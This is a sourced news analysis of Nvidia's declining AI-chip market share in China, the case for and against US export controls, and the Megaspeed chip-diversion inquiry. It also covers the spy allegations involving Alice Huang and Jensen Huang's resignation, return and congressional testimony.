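Nvidia had 34% of China's market for data-centre AI chips in the first half of 2026 and Huawei had 28%, according to figures from the research firm IDC in TechNode's *Nvidia's China AI-chip share falls to 34% as Huawei reaches 28%* (2026). In an interview quoted in *Nvidia loses its AI chip edge in China* (2026), Huang said Nvidia's share was about 95% before the export controls.

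Nvidia shipped 678,000 accelerators to China in those six months, 44% fewer than a year earlier. Huawei shipped 572,000, up from just over 300,000. Alibaba's chip unit T-Head had 7% of the market, Cambricon 5%, Baidu's Kunlunxin 4% and Hygon 3%, according to 凤凰网's *英伟达中国数据中心AI芯片市场份额降至34% 出货量同比降44%* (2026). IDC does not specify which Nvidia products it counted. Licensed H200s cannot explain the total, because the first ones arrived in August. The rest must have been weaker or older chips, or restricted ones that entered China by other routes.

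These shares are based on the number of chips, regardless of speed. Li (2026), in *China's AI chip share tops 50%, but Nvidia still rules frontier training*, reports that Chinese makers had passed 50% of the market by July, but Nvidia still led in training the most advanced models.

### The case for selling and the case for controls

Huang's argument depends on the software habits that protect Nvidia elsewhere. Chinese companies, he argues, will buy AI chips from someone. If they buy Nvidia's, their programmers keep writing for CUDA, and the models they release run best on American hardware wherever people use them. If a ban forces them to move their code to Huawei's chips, they have little reason to come back once they have done that work. Huawei gains revenue and a base of software, and can then compete with Nvidia in other countries. Huang values the Chinese market at $50 billion, and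 in April 2026 he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that conceding it was "a disservice to our country".

Supporters of controls argue that Chinese factories cannot yet make enough advanced chips to meet demand, so an imported Nvidia chip adds to China's supply and takes little business from Huawei. They also argue that the same chip can serve a chatbot company or a military laboratory, and the seller cannot reliably tell which. Tom Cotton, the Republican who chairs the Senate Intelligence Committee, said he had warned the administration "from the start" about China obtaining chips through smuggling and remote access, according to BNN Bloomberg's *Jensen Huang's return to Nvidia fuels Washington fight over China's chip access* (2026). Brian Mast, the Republican who chairs the House Foreign Affairs Committee, mocked Huang for wanting Americans "to trust the CCP", the Chinese Communist Party,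 Semafor reported. In January 2026 his committee voted 42 to 2 for the AI OVERWATCH Act, which would let Congress block chip exports.

Much depends on whether a chip sold to China replaces a Chinese one or adds to the supply. Nvidia's share fell from 95% to 34%, as Huang predicted, and Huawei has plainly gained. But when Washington lifted its ban on the H200, Beijing kept most of the chips out to protect its own chipmakers, which weakens the case for Huang's remedy. A government that rations imports can admit just enough Nvidia chips to fill gaps in its supply without letting its developers become dependent on them. Huang can reply that the American restrictions pushed Beijing into this policy, though China had been trying to build its own chip industry long before 2022.

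### Does China's military rely on Nvidia?

Huang has said that China's military does not rely on Nvidia's chips and that worries about military use are overblown. In June 2026, Mickle and Ana Swanson, who covers trade for The New York Times, reported on a study that tested the claim. Wirescreen, a software platform with data on Chinese companies, examined 3,800 procurement records for high-end chips and computing from 2019 to 2025. In more than 500 cases, units of the People's Liberation Army sought Nvidia chips by name or technical specification, according to *Chinese Military Sought Nvidia Chips for Years, Report Says* (2026).

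The requests came from nearly every branch, including units that simulate nuclear explosions, carry out cyberattacks and plan war games. Requests for the A100, A800, H100 and H800 came both before and after the United States restricted those chips. In January 2024, a cybersecurity unit in Beijing asked for four servers with A100s that could run hashcat, a password-cracking program.

Some records show suppliers agreeing to the military's terms, but none documents a final delivery. John Costello, the analyst who wrote the study, told the Times that the data showed "directly and irrefutably" that American technology was equipping the Chinese military, but purchase requests cannot prove that. Some bids by the Jiangnan Institute of Computing Technology, a military research centre, failed after the controls of 2022 and 2023, and the institute had to relist them in another form. Costello takes this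 as evidence that controls slowed the military down. He estimates that it needed about a year to adapt, by lowering its technical requirements and buying through new kinds of companies, some of them shell companies.

Nvidia's spokesman, John Rizzo, replied that advanced AI systems typically use 100,000 chips or more, far above the numbers in the records, and that the military also asks for Huawei's chips. He said China had enough domestic chips for all its military uses, "with millions to spare". His point about scale is fair for training a leading model, but it does not apply to cracking passwords, for which the unit requested only four servers, usually holding 32 A100s in total. "Millions to spare" is also hard to reconcile with IDC's figures, which put Chinese makers' combined shipments to civilian and military customers at no more than 1.3 million accelerators in the first half of 2026.

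The study makes it hard to dismiss military demand as overblown, since the requests continued for six years and through two rounds of controls. It does not refute Huang's statement, because an army can want a product without depending on it. Fewer chips may have arrived than the requests imply, or more, because public tenders leave out secret purchases. Tenders also leave out rented chips, and Wirescreen found that research institutes linked to the military were increasingly using chips remotely in commercial data centres.

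## What did the Times find about Nvidia chips reaching China, and what followed?

Mickle and his colleagues also investigated Megaspeed, a Singapore-based cloud company that buys Nvidia's GPUs and rents out access to them. American investigators suspect it of sending large numbers of the chips to China.

### How the reporters found Megaspeed

Mickle first heard of Megaspeed through industry talk in August 2025. He already knew that US officials suspected data centres in Southeast Asia of smuggling chips. In the interview that Roush excerpted, he said the reporters then found a LinkedIn photograph of Jensen Huang at an industry party, sitting beside a woman who claimed to be Megaspeed's chief executive. She was Alice Huang, a Chinese citizen who is not related to Jensen Huang.

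Ana Swanson, Mickle's co-author on the military procurement story, said the reporters also found videos of the two at that party, held in Taiwan in 2024, and at a dinner in 2025. They did much of their research in Chinese. For Swanson, "the clincher" was trade records showing huge shipments of Blackwell systems, then Nvidia's most advanced, from California to Malaysia.

Those records were better evidence than the pictures, since a chief executive sits beside many customers. They showed that a little-known company was receiving equipment worth a great deal, but not what happened to the equipment after it reached Malaysia. Most of the later dispute about Megaspeed is about where the equipment went from there.

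In its first article, published on 9 October 2025, the Times revealed the social contact between the two Huangs and reported that US officials were examining whether Megaspeed helped Chinese technology companies get round export controls.

Deutscher (2026), in *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang was targeted by a Chinese spy*, summarises what the Times learned about Megaspeed. In about 2024 a Commerce Department official visited a Megaspeed data centre in Malaysia and found GPUs still in their boxes. That raised suspicions that Megaspeed meant to ship them elsewhere, and the department opened an inquiry. Times reporters visited the company's Singapore headquarters and read its corporate documents. They found that its Singapore director, who appears to own it, lives in China. The documents once listed Alice Huang as managing director, but Megaspeed reportedly removed her name after the inquiry began.

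Investigators have to establish whether Megaspeed's GPUs were smuggled into China or rented remotely to customers there. US rules did not generally forbid remote rental before November 2026. Boxed GPUs suggest smuggling, but the Times's sources said that about $2 billion of Megaspeed's GPUs were bound for data centres in Malaysia and Indonesia that appeared to serve customers in China, which would fit remote rental.

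### What American intelligence agencies concluded

On 29 October 2026 the Times reported that American spy agencies had concluded Alice Huang was a Chinese intelligence asset, "funneling information to Beijing". Surveillance of her had shown that she had developed a close relationship with Jensen Huang, according to passages quoted in Political Wire's *Nvidia Chief Is Seen as Target of Chinese Spy Plot* (2026). Officials believed he did not know she was trying to gather information for China, Deutscher writes. They had briefed President Trump in 2025, and he reportedly took no action.

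Outsiders cannot check this conclusion, because the agencies have not published the evidence for it. Later reporting supports part of it. ABC News' *Woman at center of Nvidia scandal* (2026) cited ABC's own sources, who said Alice Huang had been in contact with an official at China's Ministry of State Security, the country's main civilian spy agency. Jonathan Swan, Julian Barnes and Maggie Haberman reported in The New York Times' *US tracked Alice Huang’s contacts with China spy agency during Nvidia affair* (2026) that the contact lasted from spring 2025 to autumn 2026. Officials told the reporters they believed the contact was part of a wider network tied to Megaspeed.

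Contact with a spy agency does not prove that someone works for it, and the government is divided over whether Alice Huang does. On 13 November, Hindustan Times' *Alice Huang may not be a China spy* (2026) covered a report that she might not be a spy but was still a security risk. Trump told reporters that nobody had settled the question. AsiaOne's *US officials divided over Chinese spying allegations following Jensen Huang's return* (2026) reported that senior officials at the White House, the FBI and the CIA were still debating it nearly two weeks later.

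### The stalled inquiry into the chips

Well before the public knew of the inquiry into Megaspeed's chips, investigators asked Nvidia in May 2025 for its records of sales involving the company, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Placed Megaspeed on No-Sales List After Records Request*. In June a Commerce Department official and Singaporean police questioned Alice Huang about whether she had sent AI technology to China instead of its stated destination, Malaysia. The police were not satisfied with her answers and confiscated her passport. They did not find enough to charge her and let her go, but Singapore barred her from returning, as the Associated Press reported in *The Nvidia scandal brings scrutiny of Chinese access to American chip technology* (2026).

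The Justice Department took over the American inquiry in 2026. CBS News' *Lutnick, deputies impeded probes into Nvidia chip smuggling, insiders say* offers one explanation for the delay. Insiders said that Lutnick, the commerce secretary, and his deputies had held up smuggling investigations. One source said that cases "died inside Commerce" and that Commerce's own investigators turned to the FBI. The accusation comes from unnamed people in a department where staff and leadership were evidently in conflict. Lutnick is due to appear before the Senate Banking Committee on 17 December, and the committee has authorised a subpoena in case he does not come voluntarily.

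### Resignation and return

Nvidia at first defended its chief executive, Jensen Huang. A spokesperson told the Times that meeting customers was part of his job and that he spoke to thousands of customer executives every year. On 8 November the board announced an independent investigation into reports that foreign intelligence had targeted him, according to ChinaTechNews' *What Is Megaspeed?* (2026). Nvidia said it had no reason to believe that anyone had compromised its secrets or US national security.

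More reports about Huang's private life followed, and he resigned on 12 November, effective immediately. Colette Kress, the finance chief, became interim chief executive, PBS News reported in *What we know after Jensen Huang's resignation as Nvidia's CEO* (2026).

The board reinstated Jensen Huang on 23 November. *What Jensen Huang told Nvidia event after 12-hour testimony to congress* (Gooding, 2026) attributes this to assurances from Attorney General Todd Blanche and other officials that Huang was not under investigation. Huang later told senators that Trump had called him twice during his absence, and that Vice President JD Vance had offered to make officials available to reassure the board about his return.

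On the same day, the Commerce Department added Megaspeed and six affiliates to its Entity List over suspected diversion of Nvidia chips to China, as Stanciuc (2026) reported in *US blacklists Megaspeed*. American companies need a licence to export to organisations on that list. Officials had therefore penalised the buyer on the day they gave an assurance about the seller's chief executive, which makes sense if Megaspeed deceived Nvidia. But Blanche said only that nobody was investigating Jensen Huang, not that an investigation had cleared him.

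### How Nvidia checked its customers

On 1 December the Times published an investigation of how Nvidia handled the warnings about its customers. Singapore's Business Times ran a version titled *Nvidia ignored warning signs as Chinese chip smuggling fears rose* (2026).

Nvidia says that by the summer of 2025 it had put Megaspeed on a "block list" of companies it would not do business with. But the Times obtained an internal schedule for Jensen Huang's trip to Beijing that July. It listed a dinner on 16 July with Megaspeed and the leaders of an Indonesian data-centre company, and an hour on 18 July with Alice Huang, identified as "Megaspeed chairwoman". The Times does not know whether either meeting took place.

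The schedule is awkward for Nvidia even if it shows only a plan. *Megaspeed imported $787m of Nvidia chips after the 2025 ban* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Nvidia's lawyer told a White House official that Alice Huang was "not as important" at Megaspeed as she made out. But Nvidia's staff had listed her as Megaspeed's chairwoman and set aside an hour of their chief executive's time for her.

The block did not stop the shipments either. A Megaspeed subsidiary in Malaysia received more than $800 million worth of Nvidia technology between October 2025 and February 2026, according to shipping records the Times reviewed. Bloomberg had separately counted $787 million of imports after the date Nvidia said it had cut Megaspeed off.

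The equipment may have come from server makers that use Nvidia's chips, not directly from Nvidia. Jensen Huang told senators he believed diversion happened at that later stage. He also said Nvidia was still investigating companies linked to Megaspeed, including affiliates it had learned about from recent press reports. If Nvidia did not know of the affiliates, its staff could not have told server makers to refuse them, but by then Nvidia had had months of warning about Megaspeed.

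In late 2025, Jensen Huang and executives from the Chinese technology company Alibaba toured a Malaysian data centre where Megaspeed engineers were working with Blackwell chips, according to a person familiar with the visit. The Business Times article does not say that he discussed Megaspeed there.

Other cases in the investigation did not involve Jensen Huang's contacts. A reseller bought $28 million of Nvidia technology for a supposed customer in Singapore that claimed to apply blockchain to e-cigarettes and had no phone number. In Taiwan, prosecutors charged people with smuggling Nvidia's largest servers, which weigh nearly two tons. According to the indictment, one defendant texted, "Please ask the driver to prepare a forklift." In 2025, Huang had cited the servers' weight as a reason nobody could smuggle them.

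Nvidia had about three dozen people working on trade compliance out of 42,000 employees, according to Raw Story's *Scathing new report on Trump-backed tech CEO dubbed 'massive national security scandal'* (2026). Tim Teter, Nvidia's general counsel, called government reporting requirements "a nightmare" and argued that they should cover only sales above $1 billion. "We are not a big business," he said. Under that threshold, Nvidia would not have had to report the $28 million order or any of the shipments that made up Megaspeed's $800 million.

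### How much did Megaspeed buy?

Estimates range from $2 billion to $43 billion, mainly because they count different things. The Times's figure of nearly $2 billion is for GPUs that Megaspeed bought from Nvidia. Bloomberg used customs records and arrived at $4.6 billion. EconoTimes gives $4.6 billion to $4.8 billion for all the Nvidia hardware Megaspeed has acquired since 2023, including more than 136,000 GPUs. That is about $35,000 per GPU, roughly the price of a complete server divided by the number of GPUs in it, so the value and the chip count are consistent.

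These amounts measure what Megaspeed acquired, not what was smuggled, and some or all of it may still be in Malaysia and Indonesia. Tom's Hardware's *Alice Huang reportedly instrumental in securing over $7.5 billion of Nvidia AI* gives a larger estimate of more than $7.5 billion in imports and says that 240,000 restricted chips, mostly H100s and H200s, went on to China.

The highest estimate comes from Culper Research, a short seller that profits if Nvidia's share price falls. *The Hater's Guide To Megaspeed* (Zitron, 2026) cites Culper's estimate that smuggling may account for more than $43 billion, or over 20%, of Nvidia's revenue in the fiscal year that ended in January 2026. The estimate covers suspected diversion by all of Nvidia's customers, not only Megaspeed.

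Even if everything in Bloomberg's $4.6 billion figure went to China, and Megaspeed bought all of it in that one year, it would make up only about a ninth of Culper's total. Other buyers would have had to divert the rest, worth more than $38 billion.

There are other suspected channels. In 2025 federal investigators in Texas broke up a ring that allegedly replaced Nvidia's labels with those of a fake company. In 2026 prosecutors charged three people linked to a California company with conspiring to smuggle billions of dollars' worth of servers. CBS News' *2 California companies are buying Nvidia's most advanced chips* identified two more customers with Chinese owners, though Chinese ownership alone does not show that a company sent chips abroad. These cases make it plausible that the total is well above Megaspeed's purchases, but they do not add up to anything near $43 billion.

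### The denials

On 29 October Nvidia said that it had "thoroughly investigated and debunked" the diversion allegations in 2025, and that customers such as Megaspeed received ordinary business information, none of it relevant to national security. But Nvidia's account of the block list was that it had stopped selling to Megaspeed that same year, which fits poorly with the word "debunked". Nvidia may have blocked Megaspeed as a precaution while the government investigated, but it would have had less reason to keep the block in place if it considered the matter closed.

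Megaspeed said on 15 November that the press reports were "not supported by verifiable evidence" and that it had hired outside lawyers to investigate them. Bot Mutiny's *Megaspeed Says Alice Huang Left in 2025, Opens Probe* (2026) quotes the company's statement that Huang left on 30 August 2025. By that account, she was still there when Nvidia's staff drew up the Beijing schedule but had left by the time the $800 million in shipments began. She did not respond to the Times. China has also denied the allegations.

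Jensen Huang told House members on 1 December, in an interview that lasted nearly 12 hours, that he did not believe Alice Huang was a spy. In his opening statement, which CBS News published in *Read Jensen Huang's opening statement from his closed-door congressional hearing*, he denied that he had shared confidential information with her. But he said "I do not recall" 138 times, according to Ruwitch's *Nvidia's Huang said 'I do not recall' 138 times when questioned* (2026). Mast, the House Foreign Affairs chairman, accused him of "willful blindness", the Associated Press reported in *Nvidia’s Jensen Huang wraps marathon 12-hour interview, but leaves lawmakers frustrated* (2026).

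Curi (2026), in *Willful blindness*, reported that a top House Republican said Huang had "recanted" his earlier position on smuggling. Two days later, Huang told the Senate Banking Committee that, regretfully, he believed "computers are being smuggled with our chips in it", according to Mollman and Feldman (2026), in *Jensen Huang hearing*. He maintained that Nvidia had complied with export controls and said he believed it had never sold restricted chips to a customer it believed was diverting them to China.

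That last denial depends on what Nvidia believed. A company with few compliance staff will identify few suspicious customers, so it can sell to smugglers without believing that it is doing so. The Times's evidence about Nvidia's checks therefore doesn't contradict him, but it makes his denial less reassuring. Rakesh Bhandari of the University of California, Berkeley, objected that the investigation left unclear how much of the smuggling was due to willful blindness by top managers. Understaffing and an implausible e-cigarette customer are signs of weak controls. To show that managers knew, reporters or prosecutors would need more direct evidence, such as a message in which an executive discussed where the chips were going. A Justice Department official told Newsweek on 3 December that the department had no evidence of wrongdoing by Jensen Huang or Nvidia.

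### Open investigations and Nvidia's new compliance programme

The Commerce and Justice departments are conducting a criminal investigation into Megaspeed. Singapore is investigating whether the company made false declarations about its server purchases and whether servers sent to Malaysia later went elsewhere. Lawrence Wong, Singapore's prime minister, said that the chips had not entered his country. He said that Singapore does not enforce American export controls but does not want companies to use it to evade them. Senator Pete Ricketts, a Republican, has called for subpoenas of Nvidia's directors.

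The day before the House interview, Nvidia announced changes to its compliance programme. It is recruiting a chief compliance officer, who will report to both Jensen Huang and the board. Its chief security officer and a new vice president for global intelligence will report to Huang. The board has also set up a committee to oversee national security and export controls. That committee matters because two of the three executives report only to Huang, whose own dealings with a customer are at issue.

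The main technical measure is Fleet Intelligence, a tool that lets customers verify the identity and location of their GPUs for government audits. Nvidia will require specialised AI cloud companies outside the United States to use it, and will continue to inspect equipment at customers' sites. The tool covers just over 100,000 GPUs so far, fewer than the 136,000 that Megaspeed alone reportedly acquired. Jensen Huang told senators that some customers and countries might not accept the tool.

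Location checks help detect smuggling because a GPU moved from Malaysia to China would either report a location outside Malaysia or stop reporting. They would not detect a Chinese company renting the same GPU over the internet, because the chip would still be in Malaysia. To address remote rentals, Nvidia says it is applying the Commerce Department's remote-access rule worldwide. Jensen Huang conceded to the Senate that it is hard to identify the customers of Nvidia's customers: "The challenge of knowing your end users is a real problem".
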